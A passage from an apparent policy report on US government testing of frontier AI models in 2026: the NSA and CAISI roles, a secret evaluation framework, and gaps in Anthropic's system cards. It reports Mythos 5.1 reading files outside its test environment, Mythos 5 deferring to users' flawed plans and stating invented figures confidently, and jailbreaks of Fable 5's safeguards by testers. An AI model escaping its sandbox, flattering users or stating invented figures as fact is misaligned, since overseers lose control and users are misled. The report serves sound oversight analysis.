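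The announcement was deleted from the government's website within a week. ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, which carried a Reuters report, said the reason was not clear. Sources later told Gold that the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with an executive order the President planned to sign. The reviews continued. In October, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department was managing them and had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

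### Executive Order 14409

Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that in late April the office of the national cyber director was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI used by federal, state and local governments. In May, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) described a narrower expected arrangement, in which the NSA might handle classified tests of models that developers offered.

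President Trump signed the order, number 14409, on 2 June. These are its main tasks for agencies that bear on testing and on access to the most capable models:

| Task | Agencies in charge | Due | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs | Treasury, with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA | 2 July | None specified |
| Better cyber tools for civilian agencies, states and infrastructure operators, including the most capable models where appropriate | Homeland Security, through CISA | 2 July | None specified |
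| Tests of models' hacking ability, and a threshold for the most capable | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | 1 August | Tests and threshold classified |
| Voluntary framework for early government access | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | 1 August | Not classified, but unpublished |

A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the national cyber director, the White House science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials. The Commerce Department, which houses the office with the testing agreements, has a consulting role in designing the tests and the framework but no formal say in which models the new programme covers.

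Under the framework, developers can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Partners may get a model well before the public does, so testers could have more than 30 days before a public launch, although some press accounts describe the period as 30 days before release. Thirty days would be a great improvement on the one week that CAISI had with Claude Opus 4.5, but it is a maximum, and the order sets no minimum.

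The order covers only hacking ability. It includes no classified tests for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and its testing section does not name the Department of Energy. If the NNSA stopped testing Claude in March, the order would not restart that work.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the arrangement as "voluntary in form", and the White House said explicitly that the order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. CAISI tested Claude Opus 4 before its release in 2025, under the same administration, although the paper describes the arrangement as the administration's first direct engagement with pre-release testing.

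Developers cannot decline the label, even if they decline to hand over a model. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, complaining that the NSA uses a benchmark "you can't see or contest". He is right about released models, which the NSA can test much as any customer can. Before release, the NSA cannot test a model unless the developer cooperates.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the programme will have gaps if major developers decline to join, the threshold is too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks. It also warns that officials may ask developers who join more searching questions about a model's design, training data and red-teaming results, and that a government store of such details would attract spies.

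### CAISI's reports stop

A week after the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see.

Gold reports a broader instruction for CAISI to stop communicating with the public and stay out of meetings with other agencies. If officials enforced the meeting ban strictly, it would have damaged the TRAINS Taskforce, whose purpose is to bring agencies together.

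CAISI continued to test models as before, according to two sources cited in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. This fits Anthropic's account of the tests of Fable 5 in June. Transformer complains that the results had little influence because neither the government nor the developers had a legal duty to act on them.

There is a decent argument for keeping some results secret, since criminals could use a report that ranks models by hacking ability to choose one. The argument is much weaker for Chinese models that anyone can download. CAISI had published evaluations of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and again on 1 May 2026. A hostile government could run similar tests itself, so publication gave away little, while secrecy left American companies with one less source of advice on whether to use DeepSeek. Senator Ted Budd made this case to the White House on 26 June. His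 office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praised the NSA's cybersecurity expertise but asked that CAISI be able to work alongside it and publish where possible.

### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Constantin (2026) points out in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the order makes the tests and the threshold secret, but not the framework. Many observers had therefore expected to read the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

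On 4 August officials went through the framework with leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) adds Microsoft to the list. Companies that were not invited still did not know what the framework contained, and outsiders did not know who would count as a trusted partner or whether allied governments could qualify. Britain did not respond to questions from Axios, and the European Union declined to comment (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

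Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the rules. A company that knows them can plan a launch around a month of government testing, while one that does not may learn of the testing late. The disadvantage is probably modest for a small developer whose models are nowhere near the threshold, but that developer cannot check how far away they are. Gold found confusion even within AI companies about exactly which models the government would review.

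The White House told major developers that the programme would not include open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. On the same day, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was promoting the worldwide use of American open-weight models, as Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported. The exclusion is odd because testing before release matters more for open-weight models, provided they are capable enough to be dangerous. If testers find something alarming after release, a developer can restrict a closed model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it.

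### Testing a developer that the Pentagon excludes

The order refers to "AI developers" and has no special rule for a developer that the Pentagon has designated a supply chain risk. The framework is unlikely to contain such a rule, since the White House asked Anthropic to comment on the draft and invited the company to the August meeting. Anthropic was better informed about testing than many companies that had never quarrelled with the government.

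The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. He did not say which companies were taking part or whether any had supplied an unreleased model. Defense One also reported that the NSA had "carveouts" with Anthropic despite the dispute, but did not explain what they covered.

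A practical difficulty remains because "access" can mean several things. The NSA might use a model through the developer's own service, install it on a government system, or receive it to test the security of classified networks. A test with secret questions needs the model on a protected system, and the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's products from all its systems. Exclusion therefore most hinders the tests where the NSA's knowledge is most valuable. A broad enough exemption would solve the problem, as would running the test on another department's classified system.

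Anthropic had its own reasons to hesitate, because it would be giving an unreleased model to part of the department it was fighting in court. The order calls for rules on confidentiality and nondisclosure, but the public cannot tell whether those rules stop the NSA from passing what it learns to the officials who want Anthropic excluded.

Even so, Anthropic shared some very sensitive information. On 6 December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress in mathematics that could help to break encryption. The private discussions had been going on since the summer. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this research, partly because it feared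 that China would steal it. It is unclear whether all the companies paused.

This is the best public evidence that a developer excluded by the Pentagon can still warn the Pentagon's intelligence agency. It is only partial evidence about testing, because the companies reported findings from their research, which the NSA's tests of hacking ability might have missed.

### Intelligence agencies or civilians as testers

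The NSA has two advantages as a tester. Its staff know how foreign governments attack computer networks, and they can build that secret knowledge into the tests. It also has far more people, with tens of thousands at its headquarters in Maryland. VandeHei goes too far in calling it the only federal agency able to red-team the best models, since CAISI found two unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent and turned them into a working attack. Some officials told Gold the opposite, that only CAISI had the right staff. Both claims may be partly true, because breaking into networks and understanding how models behave take different skills.

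The NSA's main weakness as a tester is that it wants to use the abilities it would be testing for. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's cybersecurity chief expects AI to do work that now takes days or weeks "much faster". Defense One, citing The New York Times, adds that the agency was assessing whether Mythos could find weaknesses in networks in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. An agency that relies on a model for such work might be slow to recommend a step that would weaken it. It might also prefer a long review, which would give it a powerful tool before anyone else had one. The order requires rules on how the government may use the models it receives, but only participants know whether those rules forbid spying with a model supplied for testing.

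This conflict should be sharpest over encryption, because the NSA breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones. In early December, sooner than the companies had expected, the agency did warn the public, telling organisations to upgrade their encryption and giving specific instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic then announced that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The warning counts against the suspicion that the NSA would keep a useful weakness to itself. But officials had known about the progress for months, during which banks and hospitals could have started upgrading. An earlier warning might also have told attackers where to look, and outsiders cannot judge whether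 the delay was wise.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects instead that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and experienced staff and take no money from the developers they would assess. This would be a safeguard for most companies, but Anthropic might find it less reassuring because the Pentagon would choose the centres and already pays them under contract.

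A civilian tester such as CAISI has no spying operations to protect. Developers already have agreements with it, it can test for biological dangers as well as hacking, and it can in principle publish its results. Nextgov/FCW reported that the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, responded to the May agreements by calling CAISI "the right institutional home" for this work. Some people in the administration thought the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the testing, according to Gold.

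These advantages had shrunk by the autumn. CAISI could not publish while the June instruction was in force, and its independence was in doubt. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, says officials at the renamed CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISI's parent department had also forced Anthropic's newest models offline in June, so developers had reason to be wary of civilian testers too.

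The case for using both CAISI and the NSA is stronger. CAISI should keep the agreements and run the tests that don't require classified information, and the NSA should add the classified tests of hacking ability. The two worked together in a similar way on OpenAI's o1 in 2024. This arrangement would also suit an excluded developer, because a civilian office could receive the model and keep testing it even if the Pentagon stopped its own staff from taking part. It would fail if CAISI had to stay out of meetings with other agencies, or had to give the Pentagon everything a developer told it in confidence.

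The government seems to have moved towards such a division without announcing it. Curi's sources said the reviews took place in the Commerce Department, while VandeHei found that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally delays them. He also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, which he likens to a "secret regulatory regime". This is hard to reconcile with an order that rules out compulsory approval. The most likely explanation is that officials ask and developers comply, knowing from the events of June that the government has other ways to stop a release.

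### The accord of 29 September

Four days after the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon, Anthropic signed a voluntary safety accord with the President, as did Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the controls include protections against models getting into systems without permission, and that the President planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Microsoft, which had agreed to CAISI's testing in May, did not sign.

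The accord had no dates until the companies met the White House's AI task force in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out what each of the six agreed to do:

- By 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

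These commitments set no deadline for the auditors. The companies also choose and hire them, which is why Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "police yourselves". Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, disputes that the terms are weak. He and other officials told Curi that outside audits and reports to company boards have serious consequences under securities law, comparable to government oversight. They are partly right, since a company that hides a bad audit from its investors may face lawsuits. That gives companies a reason to be honest about what the auditors find, but it does not specify what the auditors should look for.

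An audit is also a poor substitute for a classified test. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety rules and might notice tampering with a model's training, but without a clearance could not check the model's answers against classified information. The published commitments do not give the government access to any model either.

The task force brought Anthropic back into contact with Emil Michael, who had argued for its exclusion and wrote the Pentagon's memorandum against it in March. Michael is another of the task force's vice chairs and attended the December meeting. The chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose oversight includes the NSA. Anthropic's safety commitments therefore go before senior officials from both the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

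The task force may still change the testing. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to complete its work. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, Semafor, 2026) reports that the task force asked the President's science advisers to assess the risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. That scope is broader than the June order's, although it does not name nuclear weapons.

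### What the government can learn, and who else finds out

By December the government could learn a good deal about models already on the market without anyone's permission. For the rest it needed the developers:

| Information | How the government gets it | Who else learns it |
|---|---|---|
| What a released model will do with its safeguards on | Testers use the public version | Developers and researchers "as appropriate"; outsiders can run their own unclassified tests |
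| What an open-weight model can do | Testers download it after release | CAISI published some results before the June halt |
| What an unreleased or reduced-safeguard model can do | The developer supplies it | Usually only the developer, if officials share the result |
| Training data, internal red-teaming and research findings | The developer shares them | Others, only if the developer or the government discloses them |
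| The threshold for a covered model | The NSA and its partner agencies set it | Developers and researchers whom officials choose |
| The terms of the framework | The White House holds them | Companies that take part |

The third and fourth rows matter most for spotting a danger before it reaches the public, and they are also the rows that a serious dispute between a developer and the government could leave empty. Anthropic kept cooperating in 2026 after the Pentagon had excluded it, though the framework did not require it to.

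Secrecy also stops lessons from spreading among developers. If the NSA found a way past one company's safeguards, the same method might work on a competitor's model, but the competitor would have no right to hear about it. The clearinghouse created under the June order does not cover such methods, because its job is to find and repair flaws in ordinary software. Developers can warn one another directly, as Amazon's researchers did when they reported their jailbreak of Fable 5, but a company that receives only a score from a classified test has very little to pass on.

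## Published risk assessments before and after the break

A developer that cannot publish the results of a classified test can still report that the test took place. Anthropic does this in its system cards, the safety reports it issues with its models. If the February 2026 break reduced the company's testing, the system cards should show it.

In its February system cards, Anthropic credited the NNSA with testing for nuclear risks and CAISI with tests in biology and hacking. Its cards from April and June have no section on nuclear risks or on CAISI's work. The break explains less of this change than it first seems to.

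### Who tested each model

For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February shortly before the break, Anthropic relied on the NNSA to test for nuclear risks and on unnamed partners to test for chemical risks. CAISI spent a week testing the model on biology and hacking. It gave the model hundreds of hacking challenges, had it help human specialists with real tasks, and found new flaws in working software, which CAISI planned to report to the maintainers. In biology, CAISI examined whether the model could give experts accurate protocols and usable ideas, but Anthropic did not publish the results. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has similar sections on nuclear risks, CAISI's biology red-teaming and the UK AI Security Institute's tests.

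The table compares the Opus 4.6 card with two from after the break. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| | Opus 4.6 (February) | Mythos Preview (7 April) | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (9 June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | NNSA; findings secret | No section, but outside groups tested "CBRN" risks | No section |
| Biological | Anthropic, private firms and CAISI; no CAISI findings | Anthropic and outside experts; findings given | Anthropic and private firms; findings given |
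| Chemical | Unnamed partners; no findings | Two specialists in defence against chemical weapons; findings summarised | Expert red-teamers and a trial with ten chemists; findings summarised |
| Hacking | Anthropic and CAISI; CAISI found new software flaws | Anthropic and unnamed outside testers; findings given | Anthropic, the UK institute and private firms; findings given |
| Sections named after a government tester | Two for CAISI, one for the UK institute | None | Four for the UK institute |

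Anthropic disclosed only that the outside testers of Mythos Preview included "government organizations". One of them was almost certainly the UK institute. The April card describes mock computer networks with outdated software, configuration errors and reused credentials, and the institute described its own networks in nearly the same words in June. Anthropic was not in a dispute with the British government, so it probably had some other reason for leaving out names in April. That reason could also explain why it did not name CAISI.

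The June card has no section on CAISI, but three days after publishing it, Anthropic said that the US government had helped to red-team Fable 5's safeguards before release. At about this time, the White House told CAISI to stop publishing, so the agency may not have wanted to be mentioned. Anthropic also described an unnamed partner that tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5 and got no harmful answers to single questions about cyberattacks. That partner could have been CAISI or a private firm.

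Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the missing nuclear section, because in February Anthropic named the NNSA while keeping the agency's findings secret. The dates also make a lapse in testing plausible. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February. The NNSA paused its funded work with Claude in early March, the injunction took effect on 2 April, and Anthropic published the card five days later. If the pause covered red-teaming, the NNSA had at most about a week with the model before the pause and five days after it.

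But Anthropic had also rewritten its safety policy in February. The old policy had thresholds for CBRN weapons as a group. Anthropic first applied the new policy to Mythos Preview, which it assessed against thresholds for chemical and biological weapons only. It may have dropped the nuclear section because the new policy did not require one. The NNSA's pause is therefore better evidence of a lapse than anything in the card.

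A missed nuclear test mattered less for Mythos Preview than it would for Fable 5, because only selected partners could use Mythos Preview. Anthropic could still use the nuclear classifier to flag worrying conversations, but not to measure whether a new model's answers had become more useful to someone building a nuclear weapon.

Anthropic continued to name some testers and not others. In July it credited the UK institute with further tests on mock networks. In September it reported that a tester, identified only as "a partner", had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside the environment.

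### What OpenAI's and Google's reports add

OpenAI and Google kept their Pentagon ties, but their reports are hard to use as a guide to what Anthropic would have published without the break, because the companies report in very different detail. In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, called OpenAI's system card for that model "stingy" after reading Anthropic's for Mythos and Opus 4.7. OpenAI had a contract for the Pentagon's classified network by then, so a thin card is not a sign of bad relations with the government.

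*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares the June card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, assessing how transparent and verifiable they are. Readers can learn from such comparisons which developers support their claims with evidence, but not whether a developer had a classified test that it was not free to mention.

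Good relations do not guarantee a classified test either. In early 2025 OpenAI had to assess nuclear risks without classified information, despite its close ties to the national laboratories. Anthropic was less well connected but had classified nuclear testing at the time, so the break may have made its nuclear testing more like OpenAI's.

### Substitutes for the US government's testers

Hacking is the easiest of these risks to test without US officials, because a tester can see whether an attack works. The UK institute found that Mythos 5 broke through a mock company network from start to finish in six of ten attempts. No model got all the way through a similar network with some basic defences, but Mythos 5 reached step 21 of 23. The institute also found Mythos 5 better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at expert-level hacking tasks. Anthropic published these findings at length, so the public learned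 much more from the British tests than from CAISI's.

Within a few hours of testing Fable 5's safeguards, the institute also had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about hacking. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, though not a complete long one. In a public contest against very similar safeguards, participants made about 100,000 attempts and found only two jailbreaks, each for a single task. The contest was harder in some ways, because participants could not automate their attacks through Anthropic's programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block. Even so, the institute's early success suggests that a skilled team with good access can find weaknesses that a large crowd misses.

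The institute can draw on British secrets. When it renamed the institute in February 2025, the British government said the institute would work with the national security community and the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Britain also has nuclear weapons, and a 1958 agreement lets it exchange weapons information with the United States. So British experts could, in principle, check Claude's nuclear answers. But they would have to keep most of their reasons from Anthropic, as the NNSA did, and could not pass on American secrets without American consent. The institute's findings in the June card concern hacking and the model's own behaviour, so they do not fill the gap in nuclear testing.

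Before the break, private firms did much of the work in biology. Deloitte designed one of the trials for Opus 4.6, and SecureBio and Signature Science helped write other tests. The graders in a separate trial of creative biology included former government personnel. Such people may know which problems defeated earlier weapons programmes, and can focus a test on those problems. But they must still keep the secrets they learned, and their knowledge of current threats goes out of date because they stop receiving new intelligence when they leave government.

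Anthropic expanded its chemical testing quickly. In February it ran no specific chemical evaluations of its own. By April it had two specialists red-teaming Mythos Preview, and by June it had compared seven chemists using Mythos 5 with three who had only the internet. That comparison is a start, but ten people are too few to measure a modest effect. Anthropic has published nothing comparable for nuclear weapons, where the law makes it much harder to write an accurate answer key.

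### What a laboratory trial can measure

Another substitute is an open experiment on whether people get further with an AI model than without one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Of those with access to AI, 5.2% completed a core set of biology tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The difference was not significant.

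The researchers did not need classified information to get this result, because they could choose harmless tasks, assign people to groups at random and see who succeeded. A trial like this also captures physical mistakes and misread instructions, which a written test cannot. A model may score very well on written questions about laboratory work and still be little help to someone who has never done any.

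So few people finished, however, that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If 5% of novices could complete the tasks unaided and AI doubled that to 10%, a trial with about 76 people in each group would detect the difference only about one time in five. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so the result is a poor guide to what Mythos 5 could do for a novice.

A larger trial with newer models would remove both problems but would still not show whether the tasks matched the ones on which real attackers get stuck. A group with a trained biologist gains little from help with basic laboratory work but might gain a lot from help with a later step. To know which step, researchers need information about real threats, much of which is secret. Officials could help without revealing much by suggesting harmless tasks that resemble the difficult step, and the experiment itself could then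 remain open.

### How a missing test changes a release decision

A developer without a classified test still has to decide what to release. Suppose it can release a model freely or restrict its answers. Restricting the model deprives legitimate users of 5 units of benefit. Releasing it freely causes 100 units of harm if the model is dangerous and none if it is harmless. The restrictions would prevent all of that harm.

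If the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, releasing it without restrictions has an expected loss of 10, so the developer restricts it at a loss of 5. Nine times in ten, this blocks harmless work. A perfect test would let the developer restrict only the one model in ten that needed it, which would cut the average loss to 0.5. If the developer puts the chance at 2%, an unrestricted release has an expected loss of only 2, so the developer releases the model and, one time in 50, does serious harm. The same test would cut that average loss to 0.1.

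In June 2026 Anthropic was worried about biological risks from its models. Its policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having crossed CB-1. It judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

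The assessment's strongest evidence of danger came from a harmless exercise in protecting rice from an imaginary engineered disease. Three general microbiologists and three plant disease specialists each worked with an expert in using AI models. Two of the three generalists' teams beat all three specialists' teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans, which took 16 hours with Mythos 5, would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without it. Six teams are a very small sample, but the result is what one would expect if the model were starting to replace rare expertise.

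However, the model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it tended to go along with a user's flawed plan, sometimes after detecting the flaw. In another trial, five teams worked on plans for a biological catastrophe, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic also thought that models generally do worse in real work than on well-defined tests.

Anthropic responded by restricting Fable 5. When a filter detects a question about advanced biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. thezvi noted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that "a (sometimes comically) broad range of biological questions" triggers the filter. Anthropic admitted that it had favoured wide coverage over precision to launch sooner. It promised to make the filters more precise, and planned to give vetted researchers access to Mythos 5's full abilities in biology.

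Better relations with the government might have narrowed the restrictions somewhat. Officials could have told Anthropic which subjects worried them least, so the filters could allow them. But the restrictions were too broad partly because of haste, which no briefing would have fixed. Anthropic also could not check in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work. A government laboratory might be able to test some of them, though making a dangerous one could look like weapons development.

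Anthropic's decision also rested on a judgment about foreign governments. It thought a determined, well-resourced state might have a significant chance of getting at the unprotected model, for instance by stealing it, but it did not think such states were currently making this a priority. Intelligence agencies are much better placed than a company to judge those states' priorities, and if Anthropic was wrong about them, filters on the public model would not have helped.

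The opposite error, missing a danger, is harder to illustrate because the developer would not know it had made one. The red-teaming of Mythos Preview shows how it could happen. Several experts found the model most helpful in the areas they knew least about, but one warned that they might be failing to notice its mistakes there. Chemists testing Mythos 5 had to recalculate each figure it gave because it presented invented figures as confidently as sourced ones. A team without the right specialist could therefore dismiss a correct answer as invented.

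### The changing biology thresholds

Anthropic also changed what counted as a warning. In one of its trials, biologists write instructions for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, and graders check for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure. Anthropic had earlier decided that an average below 4.5 failures would be an important sign of growing ability. In February it made the threshold much stricter, lowering it to 1.8. Two months later, people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which would have met the old threshold but was still far above the new one.

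Anthropic chose the new figure after consulting experts and said it better reflected the difficulty of carrying out a written protocol. That argument is fair, since a protocol with four fatal errors does not work, but a capable team might find and correct four errors where a novice could not. The right standard therefore depends on who might use the model.

The higher threshold changed too. In April, a model crossed it if it could "significantly" help well-supported groups make new weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. Anthropic conceded that a very literal reading covered Mythos Preview and many other models, because they already made such groups more productive. By June, a model had to be able to substitute for the rare experts whose absence is now the main obstacle. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short, although it thought the model could probably speed up expert teams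 and materially improve their chances of success. That would have been hard to distinguish from "significant" help under the April wording.

Anthropic said it had always meant the threshold to mark a major change, comparable to continuous access to a world-leading expert. It had announced in its April card that it would probably revise the wording, which supports this explanation. It also added restrictions in June even though it judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, so the new definition did not simply clear the way for an unrestricted release. Still, a company with a commercial interest in releasing the model was deciding how much help was too much. Officials who knew what real weapons programmes lacked could have provided a useful check if they were willing to tell Anthropic when it was wrong.

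Anthropic concluded that its July model had passed the lower threshold but not the higher one, and it reached the same conclusions about Mythos 5.1 in September. MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, traced the newest automated test for the higher threshold to the Opus 4.8 card of 28 May. But Anthropic had already used a version of that test, which asks a model to design RNA sequences, on Mythos Preview in April. Reusing a test makes models easier to compare, but a test from April cannot cover a danger that people recognised only later. Anthropic also relied on human trials.

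Anthropic again treated Claude Opus 5.5 as past the lower threshold later in September, and in November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. A model can succeed at a crucial step for the first time while its average score hardly changes. Officials who knew which obstacle had stopped a real weapons programme could test whether a new model overcame it.
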